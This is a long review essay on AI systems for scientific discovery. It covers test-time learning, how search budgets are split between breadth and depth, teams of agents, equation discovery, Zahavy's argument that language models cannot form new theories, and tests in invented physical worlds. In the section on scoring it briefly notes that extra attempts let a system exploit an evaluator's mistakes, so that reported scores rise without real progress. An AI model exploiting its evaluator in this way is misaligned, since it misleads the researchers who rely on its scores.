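Building on earlier solutions cut the kernel's running time by 61% without any learning. Learning without building on earlier solutions cut it by less than 2%, but adding learning to a search that did build on them cut the remaining time by 42%, enough to beat the best human kernel, which ran in 1,371 microseconds. The benefit of learning therefore depends on the search method used with it. The training objective also mattered, since ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the frozen model by only 4%.

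This is the most direct evidence that learning on a problem can improve results in ways that more attempts don't, but it covers only one task, and apparently one run of each variant. The comparison also gives each variant the same number of attempts, not the same amount of computation. Training on a token can take three times as much computation as generating it, so the frozen model, which only generates, could have made up to four times as many attempts with the same computation. That might not have helped much, because its scores had already stopped improving.

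Learning mattered less on other problems. On the blood-cell data, a frozen model running OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70, almost as high as TTT-Discover's 0.71. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts alone beat AlphaEvolve and achieved about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record. OpenEvolve did worse than independent attempts there, but its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish an answer.

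The starting model matters too. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, TTT-Discover reached 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, just short of the human record. The method and the number of attempts were the same, so beating the record depended on what the larger model had learned in its original training.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a possible way to reduce the compute needed for learning. The method trains only a small model, which suggests high-level changes, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the full solutions.

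### Dividing a budget between breadth and depth

A system with a fixed budget has to decide how many lines of work to pursue and how far to take each one. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, studied this with a method called SimpleTES, which leaves the model's weights fixed. The software's documentation, WILL's *SimpleTES*, gives the approximate number of evaluations as

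N ≈ C × L × K.

C is the number of separate lines of work, L is the number of refinement steps in each, and K is the number of candidates at each step. The system evaluates all K candidates but adds only the best to the line's history. More lines let it try different directions, more steps let feedback accumulate, and more candidates reduce the risk of building on a weak idea.

Ye and colleagues applied SimpleTES to 21 problems in six fields, using gpt-oss models. They more than doubled the speed of a widely used statistical algorithm, reduced the overhead in routing quantum circuits by 24.5%, and improved the Erdős bound. According to besthub.dev's *Open‑Source Models Dominate 21 Scientific Discovery Tasks with SimpleTES*, they used 32 lines, 100 steps and 16 candidates on the Erdős problem, and reached a bound of 0.380868. That implies 51,200 evaluations, twice as many as TTT-Discover used.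 If these second-hand figures are right, a frozen model slightly beat the model that learned, so a larger and well-organised search can replace learning, at least on this problem.

The attempts from a search can also become training data. Ye and colleagues trained models on successful lines of work, and the trained models solved new problems that the original models had failed to solve. Computation used on one problem can therefore improve a model's ability on others, which makes inference compute harder to distinguish from training compute.

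The best split between breadth and depth varies. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) fixed the budget at 256 evaluations on ten engineering tasks and varied the number of separate refinement chains that shared it. A single chain of 256 steps did best, with a normalised score of 1.00. Four chains of 64 steps did almost as well, at 0.99, but 16 chains of 16 steps scored 0.91.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared three search programs using 40 runs of up to 200 steps. The best way to divide the budget between more runs and longer runs depended on the program and the task, but it often meant stopping runs well short of 200 steps to allow more of them. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) suggests this is because deeper refinement helps mainly when the current approach is already promising, and can otherwise commit the system to a weak one. Stronger models are more likely to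 start with an approach worth refining.

Better selection can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) modifies SimpleTES by limiting the information the model sees when generating ideas and using past experience to choose which ideas to test. On five scientific tasks, the modified version reached higher final scores than SimpleTES alone and passed SimpleTES's final score after fewer evaluations.

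### Teams of agents

Agents can also share their results while they work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this beats independent attempts, using the same number of agents in both setups and running each agent for 12 hours. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks, including kernel writing, geophysics and formalising a mathematical proof. Agents in a team could post notes on a shared forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

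The best of ten 10-agent teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 27%, but it falls to about 12% without the proof-formalisation task, where the best score rose from 19.0 to 54.8.

A simple statistical model explains why small teams do well. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent samples is roughly

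μ + σ × √(2 ln N).

Extra samples raise the second term slowly, while any increase in the average adds fully to the result. On one machine-learning task, individual agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Using exact values for the expected maximum rather than the approximation, the best of 100 agents should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. The predicted gain is 13%, and Wang and colleagues measured 17%. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the change on 9 of the 12 tasks and was least accurate where scores were far from normally distributed, for example because many attempts failed.

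Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100. Ten teams of ten scored 8 to 30% higher than one team of 100. Agents copied each other's best solutions, which helped small teams but made large ones converge on a single approach. The evidence for the exact turning point is weak, because they ran each large team only one to five times and the forum didn't list all the old posts for the largest teams. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents, so 100 is not a general limit on how many agents are useful.

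Other ways of using the same budget did less well. On the machine-learning task, extending an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while having two agents share notes for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. Adding a manager made teams perform worse on three tasks, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

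A stronger model can reduce the benefit of teamwork. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored well on some of the tasks when working alone, which left little for a team to improve. At equal cost, teams using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat agents using the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks, where coordination and repeated sampling made up for the weaker model.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide work within a team that has a lead agent. The task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behavior, without seeing its code. Teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The study didn't match budgets, so it doesn't show whether a team beats independent attempts at the same cost.

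They did find that teams performed best for their cost when the extra agents only explored the program's behaviour and planned, while the lead wrote and checked the code. Adding more of these planners kept improving results, but extra coders and checkers stopped helping beyond four. More coders split the program into more files for the lead to combine, and more checkers found little new. On another benchmark, which supplied the file layout in advance, extra coders helped most. Extra agents are most useful at whatever step is holding up the work, and in research that step may change from day to day.

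### Finding an equation and finding a law

Better scores on these tasks do not necessarily mean better theories. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 24 biology problems and 25 materials science problems in which a known formula had generated the data. The model received a description of the variables and 4,000 data points, then wrote programs that proposed a formula and fitted its constants. The search favoured programs whose predictions came within 10% of the data.

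More proposals improved the fit, but the number made in each round, which Lin and colleagues call the width, mattered most. On the biology problems, making 128 proposals one at a time gave an average accuracy of 96.5% on the training data. Making them 32 at a time gave 98.4% and took about a fifth as long, because the proposals could run in parallel. The best width was 2 for budgets of 4 to 16 proposals and rose to 32 for a budget of 128. Once the width was right, simple search rules did slightly better than the more elaborate OpenEvolve.

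This seems to conflict with *Frontier-Eng*, where one long chain did best, but its chains never shared results. In Lin and colleagues' search, each wide round could build on the best formulas so far. Dividing that search into isolated groups didn't reliably help either.

The experiment doesn't establish whether more search finds the true law. Lin and colleagues knew the formulas behind the data, but they scored only the predictions and didn't report how often the search recovered a formula. A wrong formula can fit closely over a limited range. For example, some of the biology formulas contain the term P^0.33, where P is the size of a population. The straight line 0.78 + 0.22P stays within about 3% of that term between P = 1 and P = 3, but at P = 100 it gives 22.8 instead of 4.6.

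Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out data closely followed accuracy on the training data but sometimes fell at larger budgets, a mild sign of overfitting. The held-out points came from the same range as the training data, so they can't rule out errors like the straight line's. The benchmark also includes a test set from outside that range, but they report results only for the one within it.

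Even recovering the exact formula wouldn't show that a system had formed a theory. In a search that scored only fit, going from Planck's interpolation formula to the packets of energy would not have improved the score.

### What people put into the score

All these systems rely on a score that people fixed in advance, and it is nearly always continuous. The score takes little compute, so a system can test thousands of candidates, and because it is continuous, it shows which of two imperfect solutions is better. TTT-Discover can't learn when every attempt gets the same reward, because its objective then gives them all the same weight. If a problem gives credit only for a complete solution, the system therefore gets no guidance until its first success. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method currently works only with continuous rewards, and they consider extending it to problems with rare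 or all-or-nothing rewards the most important next step.

Defining the score can take considerable theory. In the Erdős problem, a result by Peter Swinnerton-Dyer means that a suitable step function proves an upper bound on c. The system could therefore search for a list of step heights instead of constructing splits for ever larger n. TTT-Discover's record is a function with 600 steps, and a computer can directly check the bound it gives. Humans chose the question and also supplied the mathematics that let a program score answers to it.

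The score can also differ from what researchers want. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) calls a system's ability to propose original work "generative taste" and the accuracy of its evaluator "evaluative taste". A better search can improve the reported score without improving the evaluator. Extra attempts also give the system more chances to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, as with the imperfect verifiers discussed earlier.

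TTT-Discover improved accuracy scores on the denoising benchmark, but Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the work, warned that such gains may not lead to new biological insights. He recommended testing the algorithm on tasks that biologists care about. Those tests are slower and harder to reduce to a single number, which is why researchers used the simpler score.

### When each test is expensive

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Discovery Models* that scientific discovery needs a different kind of search from mathematics and programming because testing candidates is expensive. If a laboratory test costs $100, testing 25,600 candidates costs $2.56 million, while generating them costs about $500. Language models can propose plausible molecules or experiments, but the probability a model assigns to a candidate does not reliably predict how well that candidate will perform, so a system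 limited to a few tests needs a better way to choose them.

Their solution combines a language model with a statistical model called a surrogate. After each round of tests, the surrogate uses all the results so far to predict how well new candidates will perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The system uses these predictions to guide the language model's next proposals and to decide which of them to test. For example, it might test a candidate with a predicted score of 9 ± 4 before one with a predicted score of 10 ± 1, because the first could turn out much better and would give the surrogate more information.

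Yu and colleagues tested this approach on three kinds of problem. In a search for better ways to train a small neural network, it reduced the error measure 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its earlier results. In antibody design, where lower binding energy is better, it achieved 18.2% lower energy than the language model alone after 200 evaluations. In molecular design, it scored more than 60% better on a measure of performance across several goals than either the language model or a conventional statistical search alone. Its antibody result was only competitive with an older method built for antibody design, so its advantage over specialised search is less clear.

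These results suggest that a surrogate can help a system learn more from a small number of tests. But in all three cases computers could calculate the scores, so the results don't show how well the method works when a laboratory assay takes weeks or gives inconsistent results. A surrogate is also least reliable for candidates unlike anything the system has tested. Yu and colleagues use the word "discovery" only for reaching such candidates, not for testing uncertain candidates of a familiar kind. The language model can propose an unfamiliar candidate, but the surrogate may have little basis for recommending it.

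Their definition also excludes discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the evaluation procedure or the objective. That leaves out much of theory formation. For example, someone fitting planetary orbits before Newton would have had no reason to score a theory on tides or cannonballs as well, unless they already suspected that the same law governed them.

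## The argument that language models cannot form new theories

Some researchers doubt that a language model could form a theory like Newton's. Tom Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can work out what follows from a theory's premises but are "structurally incapable" of forming new ones. Zahavy is a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

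### Peirce's inferences and Einstein's diagram

Zahavy takes his terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who classified inferences by how they combine a rule, a case and a result. Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. For example, an astronomer can use Newton's laws and the planets' present positions to work out where the planets will be next year. Induction goes from cases and results to a rule, as when Kepler found his third law in a table of the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods.

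Abduction goes from a rule and a surprising result to a case that would explain the result. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's laws implied. They kept the laws and proposed that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, caused the extra shift, but no such planet exists. Abduction can also produce a new rule, as when general relativity explained the extra shift by replacing Newton's law of gravity.

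In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. Scientists jump by intuition from sense experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. They then deduce consequences from the axioms and compare them with experience. Einstein thought no logical path led from experience to the axioms.

Zahavy's argument about general relativity has five steps:

1. Data did not force the theory on anyone. Newton's theory had one small known anomaly, and astronomers thought Vulcan would explain it.
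2. A system that learns by compressing data or reducing prediction errors would therefore have had almost no error to work on.
3. Deduction could not have supplied the axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.
4. Einstein reached them through thought experiments in which he imagined physical sensations.
5. Language models have read about falling but have never felt it, so they can't make the same jump.

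The conclusion applies only to language models. Zahavy suggests that "world models" could supply the ability they lack. These systems, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, simulate an environment in which an agent can act and see what happens.

### From the falling observer to the field equations

Einstein's 1905 theory, special relativity, covered only observers moving at constant velocity. While writing a review of it in 1907, he looked for a way to include acceleration and realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist drops all seem to fall at the same rate, because the floor accelerates up toward them. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable within a small region, which is known as the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had a theory of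 unchanging gravitational fields in which gravity bends light and slows clocks.

The general case required the mathematics of curved spaces, so Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Grossmann identified the Riemann tensor, an array of quantities that describes curvature at each point, and derived from it an expression almost identical to the one in the final theory. They then checked whether it gave Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging. Because they had made a wrong assumption about what an unchanging field looks like, they mistakenly concluded that it didn't and dropped it.

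In 1913 they published other equations, which Einstein defended for two years. By the summer of 1915 he knew that these equations got Mercury's orbit wrong and couldn't handle rotation. That November he submitted a paper a week for four weeks. The third gave the correct orbit for Mercury, and the fourth contained the final equations:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, T_ik describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant.

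The equivalence principle came early, and the equations took eight more years of derivation and checking. Zahavy treats those years largely as deduction. He thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that existing systems could in principle find the mistaken assumption by leaving out different ones in turn. His claim that models can't make the jump is therefore mainly about the equivalence principle.

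### Conflict between theories as an error signal

The second step holds only if "error" means a mismatch between prediction and measurement. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence travels faster than light, so anyone who accepted both theories in 1907 accepted a contradiction. Zahavy says that a clash of this kind, between action at a distance and the newer field theories, motivated Einstein. He also thinks a model could plausibly find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as software finds bugs in code.

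He replies that finding an error is different from finding the fix. That is true, but he concedes part of the premise, because an AI system would have had a reason to start looking. It would also have had some guidance. A program could check, as Einstein did, whether candidate equations agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's law in weak fields and give the right orbit for Mercury.

They are crude guides, though, because a candidate mostly passes or fails. A search would therefore get little guidance before its first success, as with TTT-Discover. Also, nobody treated the equivalence principle as a requirement before Einstein did. The premise holds only in that no existing score pointed towards that principle.

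### Discovery as compression

Zahavy's main target is a view he attributes to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which discovery is a search for a simple program that concisely explains the observations. The pleasure of discovery, on this view, comes from how quickly complicated observations become simple. One standard way to make the idea precise is to prefer the theory with the smallest total of

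L(theory) + L(data, given the theory),

where L is a length in bits. The second term is the information needed to record whatever the theory fails to predict.

If the data are planetary positions, Newton's theory plus the hypothetical planet Vulcan compresses them well. Adding a planet requires only a mass and a few orbital numbers, and general relativity shortens the description only a little by explaining Mercury's orbit. Zahavy expects a compression-driven system to add the planet.

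The result could be different if the data covered the rest of physics. Newton's theory distinguishes inertial mass, which resists acceleration, from gravitational mass, which determines the pull of gravity. Nothing in the theory requires them to be equal, but experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion. Recording the ratio to that precision takes about 30 bits for each material tested. Adding a law that the masses are equal would save those bits, but general relativity doesn't need this extra law because all freely falling objects follow the same paths through curved spacetime. General relativity also removes the conflict between Newton's theory and special relativity. These advantages would have counted somewhat in its favor if a compressor had compared the finished theories.

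Zahavy answers that this simplicity is visible only in retrospect, because Einstein first worked through wrong equations that were more complicated than Newton's. That is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but many searches also keep weaker candidates and return to them. Compression has a more basic limit as an account of discovery, which is that it provides a way to judge candidate theories, but a system still has to generate them.

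### Whether the jump needs a body

Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. This is good evidence that he used imagery, but weaker evidence that he needed bodily experience. He had never been in an elevator accelerating through empty space, so he had to work out what would happen there. Ordinary mechanics, which a model can learn from a textbook, implies that objects released inside would seem to fall together. Imagery may instead have given him the idea of considering the elevator.

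The same equations can also be derived without the elevator thought experiment. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin Yong, who points to Richard Feynman's later reconstruction of general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and assumed that a massless particle of spin 2 carries gravity. The field equations then follow largely by deduction. Spin takes only certain values, so a system could try them in turn, and it could quickly rule out spin 1, which would make masses repel each other. What counts as an axiom therefore depends on where one starts. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, so Feynman's derivation doesn't show that a model limited to the knowledge of that year could have reached the equations this way.

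Balani and Panda's own counterexample, Planck, convincingly shows that a new theory need not come from bodily experience, because his energy packets came from a mathematical problem. They also claim that Planck had no dataset to compress and was driven by classical theory's prediction of infinite radiated energy. But they accept that he already had a formula that fitted the measurements, so he did not form his theory without data.

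Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, offers a counterexample from an AI system. He defines "identity abduction" as proposing that two apparently different structures are the same, with an explicit statement of which parts correspond. In July 2026 he showed Claude Fable 5 a figure of a model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and look in their sources for possible improvements. Claude noticed that astronomers who map dark matter draw their data in the same way, and it proposed that the central mathematics was equivalent. In both cases, the operators multiply the part of a pattern with angular frequency ℓ by

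(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2),

up to a constant factor. Both therefore lose the parts with ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, where the expression is zero.

Farmer acknowledges that this evidence is a single episode that nobody has independently replicated, that he suggested the search strategy, and that he had used the same model earlier in the project. He also excludes causal and mechanistic hypotheses from his claim. Even inventing a theory of gravity may involve linking two existing structures in this way. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an identity abduction, because it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity.

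Zahavy could reply that human bodies shaped the concepts and diagrams Claude used. Farmer agrees, but points out that language models already train on the work of people with bodies, so this is no reason to expect them to fail. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) similarly argues that a system can ground its symbols without having a body.

### One case and several kinds of invention

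General relativity suits Zahavy's argument unusually well because so little data pointed to it. He still considers the jump universal and thinks that only the kind of simulation varies between fields. He suggests that in mathematics, a goal such as generality might take the place of sense experience.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, takes up that suggestion and concludes that mathematics has no single jump. He describes four sources of new ideas:

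- Mathematicians can study their own practice, as Alan Turing did when he turned a clerk following written rules into a formal model of computation.
- They can borrow from science. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a concept from physics, to tell apart abstract systems that no earlier measure could.
- They can invent a concept to solve a problem, as Évariste Galois did with groups when he explained which equations have solutions in radicals.
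- They can connect distant fields.

Gangloff thinks skill at one of these probably doesn't carry over to the others. If so, success or failure at one is weak evidence about the others. In his view, systems like FunSearch are good at finding an object of a kind that someone has already specified, such as a larger cap set. Turing, by contrast, had to decide that a clerk's routine was worth formalising before anyone could score a formalisation. Gangloff expects that today's models can't make that sort of choice, but his reasoning assumes that they only recombine what they have learned, which he says he has not proved.

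### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Even if Einstein needed bodily imagery, a language model might not, and Zahavy doesn't show that models have no other route to a new theory. Researchers also don't understand how language models work internally well enough to list their mechanisms, so the absence of a known one is weak evidence that none exists. Zahavy nevertheless kept the phrase "structurally incapable" in *Position*, the version he presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026.

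According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis. He denies only that they can invent a cause for which language has no template. But physics books in 1907 already had words for falling, weight and acceleration, and those words are enough to state the equivalence principle. If that counts as a template, a text-trained model could have reached the principle; otherwise, Zahavy needs to specify what would count. The claim is also hard to test on a current model because, as Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap*, outsiders can't search the training data to find out whether an idea is new.

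In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) made one part of the jump precise enough to test. They gave models part of a mathematical structure and asked for the rest. Category theory, a general theory of structures, supplies natural ways to complete the structure from the given part alone. The researchers added constraints that ruled out these completions and left one correct answer, apart from the choice of names.

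In their simplest example, an unknown set sits between two sets with one element each, and the natural completion gives it one element too. The constraints require an operation on the unknown set that moves at least one element, returns every element to its place when applied twice, and keeps the element linked to the input in place. The set can have at most three elements. Two aren't enough, because with one fixed, the other has nothing to swap with. The set therefore has three elements, and the operation fixes one and swaps the other two.

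On the main version of the test, three leading models gave a natural completion in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models, only one of 13,300 constrained answers used an excluded completion. Models can therefore abandon a default when a stated requirement rules it out. But the experimenters supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, whereas Einstein had to propose the key requirement himself.

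Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that current models lack something but disagree about what it is. They think a system abandons a basic rule only if being wrong uses up more and more of its physical resources. Planck spent years trying to save classical physics before he gave up on it, but a language model uses the same energy whether its answer is right or wrong. They prove that the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, depends only on the weights, the sampling temperature and the context, and conclude that this entropy can't reflect whether a problem goes beyond the training data.

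That conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of a right answer depends on the same three things, so uncertainty and error could still rise together. They do cite an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar tasks to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, barely changed. But this applies to a model answering by itself. An agent whose verifier rejects wrong answers has to keep working, so its errors increase the computation it uses.

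### Wolf's argument about questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gives a different reason for doubt in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would compress a century of scientific progress into a few years. Wolf says he was an excellent student who became a mediocre researcher, because he could answer questions but found it hard to challenge what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building models with the same weakness, which he calls "yes-men on servers".

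Wolf's examples are Copernicus, who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe when nearly everything he could have read said it was, and Einstein, who assumed in 1905 that light has the same speed for every observer. Benchmarks, by contrast, consist of questions with known answers. Wolf applies the same standard to "move 37", a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. He considers it a brilliant answer to a question set by the rules, but thinks the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go. Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated this comparison that June.

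Wolf expected models to produce very elegant proofs soon and said in advance that these wouldn't count as paradigm shifts, so proofs of famous conjectures don't refute him. A proof that introduced a fruitful new abstraction would be more relevant. He also wrote that models had not created new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. The zeta result weakens that claim because it combined several lines of number theory.

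Unlike Zahavy, Wolf blames incentives, because developers train models to be helpful and agreeable. On this view, a text-only model trained differently could challenge accepted ideas. But most challenges to well-tested knowledge are wrong, so developers who encourage more of them would also need a reliable way to pick out the few good ones.

### What would count against each side

Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it can't have read about. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and asking it to produce special relativity. Experiments with historical cut-offs put this idea into practice. General relativity would be a stricter test, because by 1905 Henri Poincaré and others had already published some of the mathematics of special relativity.

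The clearest evidence against Zahavy would be a model that, trained only on text from before a discovery, proposed the missing premise without a hint and derived consequences that later observations confirmed. His explanation would gain support if a model could form such premises with an interactive simulator but not when it used the same amount of extra computation on text. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a system in which a model creates visual thought experiments as part of its reasoning, which could be useful for this comparison.

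People who expect more compute to be enough should lose confidence if much larger models keep failing such tests, especially if the same models can derive the consequences once someone supplies the premise. An inability to do the physics would then be a less likely explanation for the failures. The compression view is easier to test separately. Researchers could write out Newton's theory with Vulcan and general relativity in the same code and compare their total lengths on the data available in 1915. If Newton's theory came out shorter even with the evidence on mass and the speed of light included, compression would have favoured the wrong theory.

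Farmer has designed a benchmark of 30 scientific figures, including decoys that look alike but differ mathematically, but has not yet reported results. He accepts that his account of how diagrams reveal hidden equivalences would lose its distinctive content if ordinary text search found them just as well. Balani and Panda predict that hardware that uses more energy when it makes errors would lose less accuracy as problems became more complex. Wolf would look for a model that disputed textbook claims without being asked and was right about as often as good scientists are when they do the same. That test would also have to count the model's wrong challenges.

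## Tests of theory formation in invented worlds and with historical cut-offs

Researchers have tested theory formation in invented worlds and with models trained only on text from before a cut-off date. Invented worlds can be used to test models of any size. Historical tests use real science, but so far they have only involved models trained on a small fraction of the compute behind today's leading systems.

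### Reading a force law out of a network

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million planetary systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict each planet's next position. The network's only inputs were coordinates and the time between them. On new systems, its squared error in predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

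To get a force law from a network that outputs positions, Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned it, training it a little further to output the strength of the force on a planet. They trained it on correct values from 9,000 simulated systems and from two points on each of 1,000 test orbits, then collected its predictions for other points on the test orbits. They used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of simple functions, to find a formula for the predicted forces in terms of the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r.

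Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search never found it. Vafa and colleagues ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions, each covering many planetary systems, and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

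They conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion is just that the network hadn't learned the right law. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so five strange formulas may just mean that the predictions were bad.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026) dates the orbit experiment to July 2026, but its description matches the paper that Vafa and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2025, so this is almost certainly the same study.

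The network's training task required little knowledge of forces. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse, and the ellipse is enough to predict the next position. A planet's own mass also hardly affects its orbit, so it can't be inferred from the coordinates. Supplying the force at two points on each test orbit partly compensated for this. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, but the resulting law, F ∝ m₁ × e^(−r), was still wrong.

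The results were similar for the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the right one. The networks had learned roughly as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a direct reply to the orbit experiment, varies how many past positions a network receives. The network's internal activity encodes the dimensions of the ellipse when it receives 100 positions and the force when it receives two. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is nearly all that is needed to calculate its next position from Newton's law. This one design choice can therefore bring the same type of network closer to Kepler's description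 of the orbit's shape or to Newton's account of the force.

However, researchers who already knew Newton's law made that choice. They also found the force with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity, and the network itself never outputs a law. The two papers show that training a network to predict doesn't guarantee that it will learn the deeper theory when a shallower description predicts just as well, but they don't show that it can't.

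### Large models in unfamiliar worlds

Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, but they don't always use it where it applies. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from each of five orbits. They supplied the force at ten of the positions, labelled only "outcome", and asked the models to predict it at the others. Most of the predictions were poor.

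In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model runs its own experiments in invented worlds. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional universe. It found that gravity there falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r², and explained that field lines in two dimensions spread around a circle instead of over a sphere. But it missed a uniform force pushing everything north, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10. The 1/r law follows from applying a textbook argument to two dimensions instead of three, but textbook physics gives no reason to expect the northward force.

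*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) splits theory-building into four stages to see where models fail. The model first reads 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what an observer would see and proposes a small set of rules that explains them (induction). It then restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to use (formulation), applies them to new situations (prediction), and looks for mistakes in its earlier work (review). Each stage runs in a new session and receives only the final written output of earlier stages. A list of banned words, such as "acceleration" and "energy", is meant to stop the model from falling back on textbook concepts.

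Zhang used three worlds:

- In the F = mv world, a push determines a body's speed instead of its acceleration. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go.
- The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises of its own accord.
- In Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. A spring that swings by 10 cm swings by only 3.7 cm after 100 seconds (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰).

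Each model made five attempts in each world. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many attempts produced acceptable rules at the induction stage, and the second is how many passed overall. Passing overall doesn't depend on the review stage, but in the first two worlds it also requires a well-organised set of rules.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
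| F = mv | 5 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Aristotle's physics | 4 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Decay World | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The overall scores of 6, 6 and 0 out of 15 understate how often the models found the rules. Claude and GPT-5.5 together found them in 25 of 30 attempts. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the rules and predictions right every time, but failed three attempts because its rules were badly organised. Gemini usually went back to ordinary physics, even though the observations contradicted it.

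Decay World was hardest partly because the models had to notice that one rate applied to springs, hot drinks, spinning tops and orbits. In 60 numerical predictions, the models always got the direction of a change right but got its size wrong 23 times. Zhang attributes these errors mostly to models treating energy as the thing that decays. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5% a second and would still be 6 cm after 100 seconds.

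But Decay World's rule contradicts itself. For small swings, geometry makes the height a pendulum reaches proportional to the square of the swing's width, so if the width shrinks by 1% a second, the height has to shrink by about 2%. Both are measurable, so the rule applies to both, but they can't both follow it. Some of the 23 "wrong" answers may be reasonable ways of resolving this conflict.

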